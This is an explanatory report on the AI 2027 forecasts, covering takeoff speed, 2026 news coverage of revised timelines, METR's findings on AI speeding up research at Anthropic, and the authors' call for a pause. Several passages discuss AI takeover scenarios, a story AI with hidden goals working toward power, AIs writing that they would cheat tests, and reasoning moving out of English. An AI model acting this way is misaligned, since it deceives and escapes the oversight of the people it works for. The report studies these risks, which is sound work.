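The update forecasts that takeoff will start later and, in the median case, proceed more slowly. The slower pace would probably lower P(T | S). When the committee votes in AI 2027, OpenBrain's AIs are making a year of algorithmic progress every week, and DeepCent is two months behind. If takeoff lasted several years, researchers could spend months investigating the same warning signs, with less risk of the AI becoming uncontrollable in the meantime.

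Lifland told AXRP that two months is a very big lead in a fast takeoff. In a slow one, AIs two months apart would be much more alike, so a company would also lose less by pausing for two months. He said slow takeoffs felt less pressing to him because people could do something about them later.

A slow takeoff might give AIs a reason to leave people alone. Filan, AXRP's host, described an argument by an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, who expects many AIs with different goals to trade with one another under something like property rights. AIs that killed the humans and took their property would have to worry that better AIs might later do the same to them. Lifland wasn't convinced, because intelligence has limits and at some point there would be no better AIs to fear. Filan replied that it might take a very long time to reach those limits.

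Assadi's argument works best if takeoff is slow and no AI is in charge. It doesn't work in AI 2027, where Agent-4 decides what its successor wants and so has little reason to fear it.

The effect of a later start is less clear. It gives researchers more time to learn how AIs acquire their goals and companies more time to protect their models from spies, but they have to use it. In the goals supplement, Kokotajlo assumed that about 95% of research effort and experimental computing power would go into making AIs more capable. In Lifland's simple model of alignment, extra years wouldn't help if the share for safety stayed the same and the people in charge made no better decisions. That is probably too pessimistic, since safety researchers would keep what they had learned, though the AIs they had to make safe would be improving too.

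A delay could also give more companies time to catch up. Lifland was unsure how correlated success at alignment would be across companies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three companies each have a 50% chance of aligning their AI. If their results are independent, there is a 12.5% chance that all three AIs are misaligned and an 87.5% chance that at least one is. If the companies all use the same methods and succeed or fail together, both chances are 50%.

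Independent results therefore make people safer if one aligned AI is enough to protect them, and less safe if one misaligned AI is enough to defeat them.

The strongest reason to think a delay could make takeover more likely is that companies would build up a stock of chips in the meantime. Kokotajlo suspected that this stock might make a late takeoff extremely fast. If he is right, the extra years would all come before takeoff, when AIs may still be too weak to show how a superintelligence's goals might go wrong.

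## January 2026: what Kokotajlo said about the stakes, and who warned of the "last technology"

The AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of December 2025, and newspapers reported on it within days. Their reports tended to confuse Kokotajlo's forecast of when superintelligence would arrive with his view of how dangerous it would be. One report also included a warning from Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who disagreed with AI 2027's timeline, that AI could be the "last technology humanity ever builds". The headline made it easy to attribute those words to Kokotajlo.

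### How the story spread

The Guardian's *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026) appeared on 6 January. It summarised AI 2027 fairly, including one ending in which all humans are killed by mid-2030, and mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. It gave the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. It added that the update had no guess for when AI might destroy humanity, which was also true of the April models. The Irish Examiner ran the same story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

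Other outlets introduced mistakes when they rewrote the Guardian's story. On 7 January, TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) had humanity dying by the "mid-2030s", where the Guardian had "mid-2030". The added "s" moved the deaths back about five years, close to the new date for superintelligence, as if the authors had revised both dates. The subheading had the "doomer scenario" pushed back to 2030, the year almost everyone dies in the original.

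eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026), published the same day, attributed to Kokotajlo the view that later timelines create "a narrow window for action". He may well think so, but the article gives no quotation or source. It also describes an ending to AI 2027 in which international agreements limit AI development. In the slowdown ending that the authors published, OpenBrain slows down for a few months without any agreement with China.

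The most extreme version appeared in the business magazine Inc., where Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027. In the AI 2027 story, April 2027 is a month after AI automates coding and more than three years before the killing.

None of these articles contains a new quotation from Kokotajlo. Those that quote him all use the same post on X from November 2025, a month before the update. In it, he wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in AI 2027.

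### Fazl Barez's warning

The "last technology" line comes from an article in The Independent headlined "AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns in 'doom timeline'". The headline makes it sound as if the expert wrote the timeline, and the opening paragraph also mentions an unnamed expert and the revised timeline together. Kokotajlo is first named in the seventh paragraph and Barez only in the fourteenth, so a reader who stopped halfway could have credited the warning only to Kokotajlo.

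No outlet seems to have explicitly credited Kokotajlo with the phrase "last technology". The phrase doesn't appear in the Guardian, eWeek, TechCentral.ie or Inc. articles, or among the errors the AI Futures Project later listed and corrected.

Barez is a senior research fellow at Oxford who works on AI safety, governance and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems. He told The Independent that he didn't agree with AI 2027's timeline but thought the project started important discussions about reducing the risks. He said that unless people solve alignment and learn to build AI safely, it could be "the last technology humanity ever builds". The headline left out that condition. He called the timing and likelihood of that outcome "an open question".

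This claim is much weaker than a prediction of doom. It has no date or probability, and someone confident that researchers would solve alignment could accept it. Barez said that among experts "nobody really disagrees" with it, which is probably too strong. Some prominent researchers, such as Yann LeCun, had spent years dismissing the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. But part of LeCun's argument is that engineers will make AI safe as they build it, so he might object to the condition more than to what follows from it.

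The phrase also resembles one from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it stayed under control. Good meant that machines would do the inventing from then on, whereas Barez was talking about what happens if control fails. Barez didn't say whether he meant extinction or something less final.

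He was most worried about "the gradual disempowerment of humanity," in which people come to rely on AI and lose the ability to think and act for themselves. This differs from the plot of AI 2027. An AI that drafts an email on request today might later write it according to its own values, send it and monitor the inbox. He also thought that AI's abilities were improving much faster than safety measures, and that AI could make existing social problems worsen faster.

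In AI 2027, people also hand over more and more to AI, but that AI has hidden goals and is working towards taking power. Barez's version doesn't require a scheming AI or superintelligence. The handover would amount to AI takeover if it became permanent and people didn't want it. But they might agree to every step, which would make it hard to say when they had lost control. Superintelligence arriving later would offer little protection, because the process could start with the AIs people already use.

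### How far the dates had really moved

Later in January, Lifland wrote a correction for the AI Futures Project. Among other things, he complained that the Guardian, the Daily Mirror and Inc. had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. This is a little unfair to the Guardian, which had called the date a guess. The AI Futures Project had tried to prevent this misunderstanding by adding a note near the top of AI 2027 on 22 November 2025. The note explained that nobody knew exactly when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been only the most likely year, but it described the authors' medians as "somewhat longer" without giving a number.

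The most misleading date was 2034, which came from a single run with Lifland's median parameters. Several newspapers had presented it as Kokotajlo's forecast for superintelligence. It wasn't Lifland's forecast either, because his median for AGI was January 2035 and he couldn't consistently have expected superintelligence before AGI.

His AGI date was also a year and a half earlier than the model's median, which puts that median around mid-2036. The single run therefore reached superintelligence about two years before half of all the runs had reached AGI. A reporter was unlikely to infer this from the website, where the AI Futures Project has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default.

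Comparing each person's median for the same milestone gives a much smaller delay:

| Comparison | Earlier date | January 2026 date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in the story and in the single run with Lifland's parameters | 2027 | 2034 | About 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

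The last two differences follow the project's convention of treating a year without a month as the middle of that year.

Most of Kokotajlo's shift of two and a half years had also happened before the December update. He was already saying "around 2030" in November. The change from that to December 2030 is about five months by the same convention, and may only reflect the difference between a round number and an exact one. Lifland's median moved half a year earlier between November and January, although he had already pushed it later in November because of early results from the new model. The January headlines therefore reported as news a change of mind that had mostly happened during 2025.

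The Independent quoted Kokotajlo's real date, "around 2030", but introduced the November post as his explanation of the December revision. It also reported "about a three-year delay", which doesn't fit its own dates of 2027 and 2034 for superintelligence. That figure probably referred to a different milestone, since three years is roughly the gap between the new model's date for automated coding and the date from the slower of the two April runs. The Guardian quoted the same post but stopped just before his date.

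Like the others, The Washington Post mistakenly treated the run with Lifland's parameters as Kokotajlo's view. It also wrongly compared the old most likely year with Kokotajlo's actual new medians, which are a different kind of date. Sheridan wrote in Inc. that Kokotajlo "forecasts superintelligence will land in 2034", but Lifland's correction did not list Inc. among the outlets that had confused the two men's forecasts.

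Even before the January coverage, people had confused Kokotajlo's most likely year, 2027, with his median. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours interviewed him on its podcast in September 2025. Rodriguez's episode summary, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, gave 2027 as his median when AI 2027 was published, but it was 2028. Nine months after the correction, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Both dates were wrong, and 2034 was for a different milestone.

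### What Kokotajlo said, and when

Kokotajlo made these statements about timing and danger in the months around the update:

| Date | Where | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2025 | Interview with 80,000 Hours | Discussed takeover, what might prevent it, and a median of 2029 for AGI |
| November 2025 | Post on X | Things were going "somewhat slower" than in AI 2027; his forecast was around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty |
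| November 2025 | Thread on X | Superintelligence would be transformative, and the world wasn't ready for it |
| December 2025 | Announcement of the new model | He still expected basically the same sequence of events as in AI 2027 |
| January 2026 | Correction, with colleagues | AGI and superintelligence would eventually arrive and might arrive soon, so people should prepare, but nobody could confidently predict the year |

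The January correction never mentions takeover. Lifland was correcting articles about dates, so the omission doesn't suggest that he had stopped worrying about it. According to the post, the authors still believed, as they had in April, that there was a need to prepare. The post also describes takeoff speed as at least as important to forecast as the date of AGI, although takeoff speed gets far less attention.

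Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have discussed takeover in any interview that January. The fullest account of his views on the danger from around this time is the September interview, which 80,000 Hours recorded almost four months before the new model came out.

### Takeover as the default

According to Rodriguez's summary, Kokotajlo expected AI takeover and human extinction by default, because a superintelligent AI could pursue its goals better without people, not because it would hate them. But he put the odds of humanity achieving a better future at roughly 25 to 30%.

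The 70 to 75% chance he left for missing the better future covers more than AI takeover. In that future, countries would coordinate on AI development, use technical checks on AI chips to enforce their agreements, and decide democratically what values superintelligent AIs should have. Instead, companies might align their AIs by luck, as they do in the slowdown ending, or a few people might keep control of AI and use it for themselves. He also told 80,000 Hours that there was a 10 to 20% chance of AGI taking much longer than about ten years, perhaps because the effort fizzled out.

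As an invented example, suppose he gave 30% to the better future, 15% to a long delay, 10% to lucky alignment without coordination and 10% to a small group of people in control. That would leave 35% for AI takeover, half of the 70% left after subtracting only the better future. His real figure could be higher or lower.

"Default" describes where Kokotajlo thought things were heading if nobody changed course, and he hoped somebody would. It doesn't give a probability. The extinction claim is still stronger than Lifland's view that a misaligned AI would probably not kill everyone. The wording is Rodriguez's and may be a little blunter than Kokotajlo would have chosen.

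The democratic part of the better future reflects a worry that would remain even if alignment succeeded. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if between one and five companies each had one to three leading AIs, running as a million copies, roughly ten minds would decide almost everything. Whoever controlled them would no longer need other people. Solving alignment would let someone choose those minds' values, but it wouldn't determine who got to choose.

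He was just as wary of the story's slowdown ending. To write it, the team had assumed an acceptable outcome and looked for the smallest change to the story that might plausibly produce one. He said it showed humanity "getting quite lucky" and called it a terrifying path. Yet he thought a significant group of people at the AI companies were aiming for something like it, in which they would win the race and then use part of their lead to work on safety. He thought most of the others were in effect aiming for the race ending, because they expected to solve any alignment problems as they went along.

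His hope for coordination came partly from the tabletop exercises behind AI 2027. He said that in probably a majority of them, the players representing America, China and other countries badly wanted some kind of deal, but each side feared that the other would cheat in a secret data centre. Inspectors could already enforce a crude agreement by shutting data centres down and checking that the chips were cold. A better system would show what the chips were doing, so that countries could ban training new AIs but keep using existing ones. He thought that doing this without exposing state secrets would take much more research.

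### Whether the real world would slow it down

The experts in the Guardian article doubted that AI would change society and government as quickly as the story describes, which the new model doesn't cover. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, said people were starting to realise that "enormous inertia in the real world" would delay any complete change in society. Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, said a government with a superintelligent computer for military work couldn't necessarily fit it into the strategic documents of the past 20 years.

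Kokotajlo had already answered a similar objection. He told 80,000 Hours that he expected most people to be doing their jobs in much the same way when AIs became superintelligent inside the companies, so slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent superintelligence. It would matter only once the AIs needed robots and factories. Rodriguez asked how far lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to learn new technology would hold back that stage. Kokotajlo replied that they would do so "enormously", and that this was why it takes "a whole year" in AI 2027.

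The team had started from how fast America converted its economy during the Second World War, when car factories switched to making aircraft, and guessed that superintelligence could do this about five times as fast. Kokotajlo reasoned that the best industrialists build factories much faster than good ones, so people can't be close to the limit. He argued that if Elon Musk can do it twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk.

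This shows that it is probably possible to go faster than people do, but not five times as fast. Kokotajlo did have a good answer to the claim that he had forgotten ordinary obstacles. The wartime economies had faced them too, so his starting point already included the time needed to overcome them.

Those economies also had governments that wanted the change, and Castagna doubted partly whether governments would use superintelligence so readily. Kokotajlo thought rivalry would persuade them, since a country that held back would lose wars to one with an army of robots, and he expected ordinary economic competition to push them the same way. If so, the inertia Murray described would have the least effect in the race between America and China that Kokotajlo feared, and more if the two countries made the kind of deal he wanted.

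### Evidence about the danger itself

When 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo what might change his mind about misalignment, he cited evidence that had little to do with when AGI would arrive. AIs had begun to write in their reasoning that they couldn't solve a problem normally and would cheat the test instead. AI 2027 had placed this sort of behaviour in 2026 or 2027. He thought it might be good news that it came early, because researchers would have longer to study it.

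He also cared why AIs cheated. An AI that cares only about scoring well on its current task is misaligned, but he considered it easier to control than one with long-term goals. Evidence that training produces the first kind would therefore be somewhat reassuring, even though it would mean training had failed to give the AI the goals its developers wanted.

He was also watching whether AIs kept reasoning in English. People in the industry had led his team to expect this to end within a few years, as it does in the story when Agent-3 switches to neuralese. He said every year without that switch was good news.

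## February to December 2026: the forecast returns to 2027 and the authors call for a pause

When Kokotajlo announced the new model in December 2025, he said he expected to move his dates earlier within a few months. He did so in April and again in August. In November he and his colleagues concluded that AI would probably automate all of AI research in 2027, as it does in AI 2027, and that companies urgently needed to pause or slow down first.

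### Grading the story

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the story's version of 2025 with what had happened. It scored each measurable prediction for pace, where 1 meant that reality was keeping up with the story and 0.5 meant that it was moving half as fast. The combined score was about 0.65. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. For example, coding agents had become useful and AI personal assistants had struggled to find users, as the story predicted.

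The scores varied a lot. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the $18 billion the authors had predicted. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AIs fix real software bugs, rose from 72% to only 74.5% by mid-2025, when they had expected 85%. Time horizons were growing about as fast as the April 2025 model required for AI 2027's dates, though more slowly than on the authors' published graph, which contained an error.

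Uplift was much further behind. The authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, so their new figure for the end of that year was about the same as their original figure for the start of the story. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. It argued that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. One of the authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the story's predictions. Revenue is good evidence that people find AI useful, but the shortfall in uplift was still serious because the story's intelligence explosion depends on it.

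At 65% of the story's pace, its one-year takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, so they used the December model to adjust the dates to mid-2028 through mid-2030. By July, new data had raised the estimated pace to about 75% of the story's. In August the authors calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if that pace continued.

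The authors also marked some predictions for 2026 as wrong. In the story, China merges its AI projects and makes buying chips a priority in mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this. They were about right that Chinese models would be six months behind, since one analysis estimated the gap at seven months.

This grading can only test the parts of the story whose dates have passed. It gives some reason to trust the authors on how fast AI improves, but none of the graded predictions concerned hidden goals, a vote to keep using a suspicious AI, or a takeover.

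### Automated coding moves closer

The authors' medians for an Automated Coder moved like this:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mainly from time horizons. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new models had kept up the fast trend that began in 2024, and METR's revised measurements made that trend look even faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That threefold cut removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new doubling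 time.

The authors also gave some weight to evidence outside the tests. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers they respected kept saying, with increasing conviction, that automated research was close. Both authors moved their median dates for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, which would put Kokotajlo's around mid-2029 and Lifland's around mid-2033.

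In August the AI Futures Project finally added the method Kokotajlo had wanted in December, extrapolating coding uplift. The simplest version assumes that the extra speed AI gives programmers (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19:

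log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The full model gave Kokotajlo an earlier date. In that model, doublings get shorter as AI takes over more coding tasks, and AI also speeds up the research that improves it.

The evidence for Kokotajlo's numbers was thin. A METR study had found uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean the extra speed doubled every two months. But the 1.25 was a median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the 4 was an average from a different survey, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Kokotajlo's five-month estimate allowed for exaggeration by employees and for the more cautious views of Lifland and Greenblatt.

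The third method used revenue. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points its AI gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. The authors guessed what revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, and calculated when its AI would be good enough to earn that much. The method is indirect because revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

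All three methods gave similar dates. This made Kokotajlo a little more confident, because he had guessed the parameters without first working out what dates they would give. But he chose the parameters for all three methods, and the authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

Lifland again put his median later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data. His 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster on the team, had a median of January 2029.

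### What METR found at Anthropic

METR changed all of their forecasts in November. A small team from METR had spent eleven weeks finding out whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the team studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, read employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

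METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup was closer to 1.3 or 3.

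Unreleased models made a big difference to this result. They ruled out the explanation that there had been a single jump in the spring, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no change in the underlying rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that explanation.

The estimate also depends on how one analyses the data. Lorica reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Most of the evidence also came from tasks with clear right answers, which are easier to automate than deciding what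 to research.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speedup, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the redactions may not hide a stronger case.

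### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

Lifland and colleagues published their response five days after METR's report. They converted METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. One can get the same number by giving AI 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

The other causes then contribute a factor of 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15, which multiplied by AI's factor gives 2. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra speed in METR's unrounded estimate gives AI nearly the same factor, 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

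The 1.7 figure describes the pace of AI progress as a whole, so AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more. Overall progress speeds up less because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, and because part of AI progress comes from training bigger models, which faster researchers don't directly affect.

A formula by Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, shows the first effect:

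software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

If researchers work ten times as fast with the same chips, software progress becomes only about 3.5 times as fast. In Planned Obsolescence's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's Ajeya Cotra accordingly described researchers as working about ten times as fast. She compared this to every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and thought the company probably couldn't have achieved the same speedup by hiring more people, no matter how many.

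This helps explain why the forecast was so far off. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave AI less than a 4% chance of speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. At the time, he thought AI was making programmers about twice as fast. If the extra speed doubled every five months, programmers would have been about 2.5 times as fast by November. Even if all research labour had sped up that much, software progress would have been only 1.65 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, and overall progress would have sped up less.

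According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3-fold in 2026. Mowshowitz thought people had less excuse for being surprised. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that the speedup was at least 1.5-fold.

The AI Futures authors considered both wrong parameters and mistakes in the model's structure, but their analysis was preliminary and they couldn't reach a firm conclusion. They worked out that a 1.7-fold speedup was five months ahead of AI 2027, which doesn't reach that level until about April 2027. In February, their estimates of uplift had been further behind the story than any of their other measures. If METR is right, AI's contribution to research went from well behind the story to ahead of it within a year.

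### Why the authors returned to 2027

Lifland and his colleagues used several methods to forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company no longer needs human researchers:

| Method | When a SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
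| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date because the surviving runs usually have AIs with better research taste, and because the method allows for further speedups as AI automates more of the work. When the authors also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later because many of the fastest runs no longer fit.

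These methods agree more closely than six independent forecasts would. Several use data from Anthropic, and the filtered model relies on a very uncertain measurement as if it were known. Suppose METR's lower figure of 1.4, which is based on all developers' models, is closer to the truth, and AI was still responsible for 80% of the speedup. AI would then have sped up progress about 1.3-fold, the top of Greenblatt's range, and the filter would have thrown out the most realistic runs and kept some of the least realistic.

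The straight-line forecast is harder to dismiss because it assumes only that the recent pace will continue for another year. It doesn't assume that AI will speed up research any further, or even that AI caused the recent acceleration. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead had cited in August, also suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 already matched expert humans' research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

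After weighing these methods, all the authors thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had given a SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Both new forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose.

The full title of their update, which says that the intelligence explosion looks likely "in 2027 After All", is a little stronger than their forecasts. In AI 2027, a SAR arrives in August 2027 and superintelligence follows in December. The authors now thought the August date was about right, but they gave only roughly even odds that AI would reach TED-AI, the milestone before superintelligence, by the end of 2027.

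Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should be shorter but gave a SAR in 2027 a slightly under 50% chance. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he worried that some people were beginning to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a realistic possibility. He wanted plans that would work if it arrived then and wouldn't fail if it didn't.

### How much of the speedup came from AI?

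Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, at first largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argued that Anthropic's researchers may have sped up partly because they had more chips for experiments. METR had ruled out training computation as the main cause, but had not ruled out this explanation.

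He calculated that twice the usual computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even without extra help from AI. On a logarithmic scale, that is almost a third of a doubling. He thought it extremely likely that Anthropic had increased its computing power for experiments by more than usual, because a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. A few days later he estimated that AI accounted for less than half of the acceleration. If it accounted for exactly half, AI would have sped up progress 1.4-fold instead of 1.7-fold.

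This is a good objection to the 80% figure, but it is based on what Anthropic had reason to do. It also weakens forecasts of an explosion more than forecasts of a SAR. The straight-line method works whether the extra speed comes from AI or from chips, if Anthropic can keep adding chips at the new rate, but a software-driven explosion requires AI to have caused most of the speedup.

Tadepalli also doubted the speedups that Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, they had used emoji to say how much faster the latest model made their work, and by October the reported speedup had reached 12-fold. Tadepalli's explainer had assumed a sevenfold speedup, which was enough for AI to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, but he now thought even a sevenfold speedup was implausible.

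His argument uses Greenblatt's formula, which implies that researchers working seven times as fast would make software progress about 2.9 times as fast. To cancel out that gain, Anthropic would have to lose 91% of the computing power it uses for experiments, so it should prefer losing that much to giving up its best AI. By a similar calculation, it should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to giving up that AI. Tadepalli suspected that few people at Anthropic would agree with either statement.

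OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that both answers implied a speedup of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. The question leaves out the help researchers already got from GPT-5.2, and it concerns a different company. But OpenAI's survey is probably the more reliable of the two, because respondents had to consider what they would give up, which answering with an emoji doesn't require.

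Tadepalli saw further evidence in Google DeepMind's return to the front of the race. If AI help were decisive, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Instead, Google's new Gemini models had caught up with those companies' public models. He accepted that Google was probably still behind on unreleased models. Even so, as Kokotajlo had expected in December, no company seemed to have a lead like OpenBrain's in the story.

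### From automated research to general ability

A SAR only has to be good at AI research. Tadepalli argued that METR's report offers no evidence about whether such an AI would soon become better than experts at everything else. People who expect AGI to take a long time often think it needs data from other fields, which automated researchers can't produce just by working faster. Someone with this view could accept all of the report's findings without changing their mind.

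In a November debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, Kokotajlo repeated his view that automated researchers would soon fix weaknesses such as the need for so much data. That is plausible but untested, and Tadepalli is right that the speedup at Anthropic doesn't test it. The AI Futures authors left some room for Tadepalli's objection in their forecasts, since they were less confident about TED-AI than about a SAR.

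Erdil's main doubt was about the software loop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10 to 20% chance that AIs working with a fixed supply of chips would set off an explosion of progress within three years, perhaps ten years' worth in six months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040, although he expected AIs to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store within about a year.

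Patel was surprised by how much they agreed. Both thought a 20% chance was already high enough for society to need a serious plan. Patel says in the introduction that Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, but in the debate Kokotajlo said only that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not" that year, and might take until 2028 or 2029.

Davidson took a position between Erdil and the AI Futures Project. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he called METR's findings strong evidence that AI would soon automate its own research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. He split the feedback loop into three steps:

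1. Better AI provides more research labour. Davidson thought this step looked much stronger than before, because a rise in ECI scores worth two years of earlier progress seemed to have produced a surprisingly large amount of extra labour.
2. More labour leads to more research overall. Here he changed his view only slightly. The speedup at Anthropic counts against the idea that faster researchers are almost useless without faster growth in computing power, but a shortage of chips could still cap the speedup at several times today's pace.
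3. More research leads to better AI. This step looked a little stronger, since some of the acceleration seemed to come from progress being easier than people had thought.

Davidson's third step is a problem for sceptics because, if AI caused little of the speedup, ordinary research must have become more productive, which also makes the loop stronger. He allowed one other explanation, that other inputs such as hiring or computing power for experiments had grown much faster than before. Tadepalli argues for that explanation, so Anthropic's actual spending on experiments could settle much of the disagreement.

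Davidson also suggested that some better algorithms might work only in very large models. If so, researchers with a fixed supply of chips might run out of improvements until the company could train a bigger model. METR hadn't seen signs of serious bottlenecks over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson concluded that an explosion "could still go either way".

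### The call for a pause

The AI Futures Project had already published a plan for slowing AI development, *AI 2040*, in July. Its "Plan A" would delay superintelligence until 2040, whereas the slowdown ending of AI 2027 delays it by only four months.

METR's report made this far more urgent. In their November update, Lifland and his colleagues called for a pause or a substantial slowdown at the companies building the most advanced AI. Ideally, they said, the whole industry would pause first, and countries would then reach an international agreement. A forecast of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 is compatible with that call because it describes what would happen if nobody took their advice.

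They gave two reasons for the urgency. The first was that companies were not on track to align a SAR, and using a misaligned one to build its successors, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4, would put people in "an extremely bad position". The second was that China could probably steal the instructions for training a SAR, and perhaps the finished model too. In August they had judged that Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of OpenBrain's 2026 security level in the story, a level meant to keep out professional criminals and disloyal employees. They conceded that the companies might be better at protecting the models themselves than at security in general.

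These warnings concern steps in the takeover story that the December model left out. The November update used new data to revise the dates for automated research, but the claim that companies aren't on track to align a SAR is still a judgement about today's methods. METR's report made the problem more urgent but didn't show how likely a SAR is to be misaligned.

Misalignment might itself slow AI development. Halstead suggested in August that AI's poor judgement and untrustworthy behaviour could become the main obstacle to automating coding, since a company can't hand over work to an AI whose results it has to check. If so, companies would have a commercial reason to work on alignment. But they would need only enough alignment to make their AIs useful, and the deceptive AI in AI 2027 is extremely useful.

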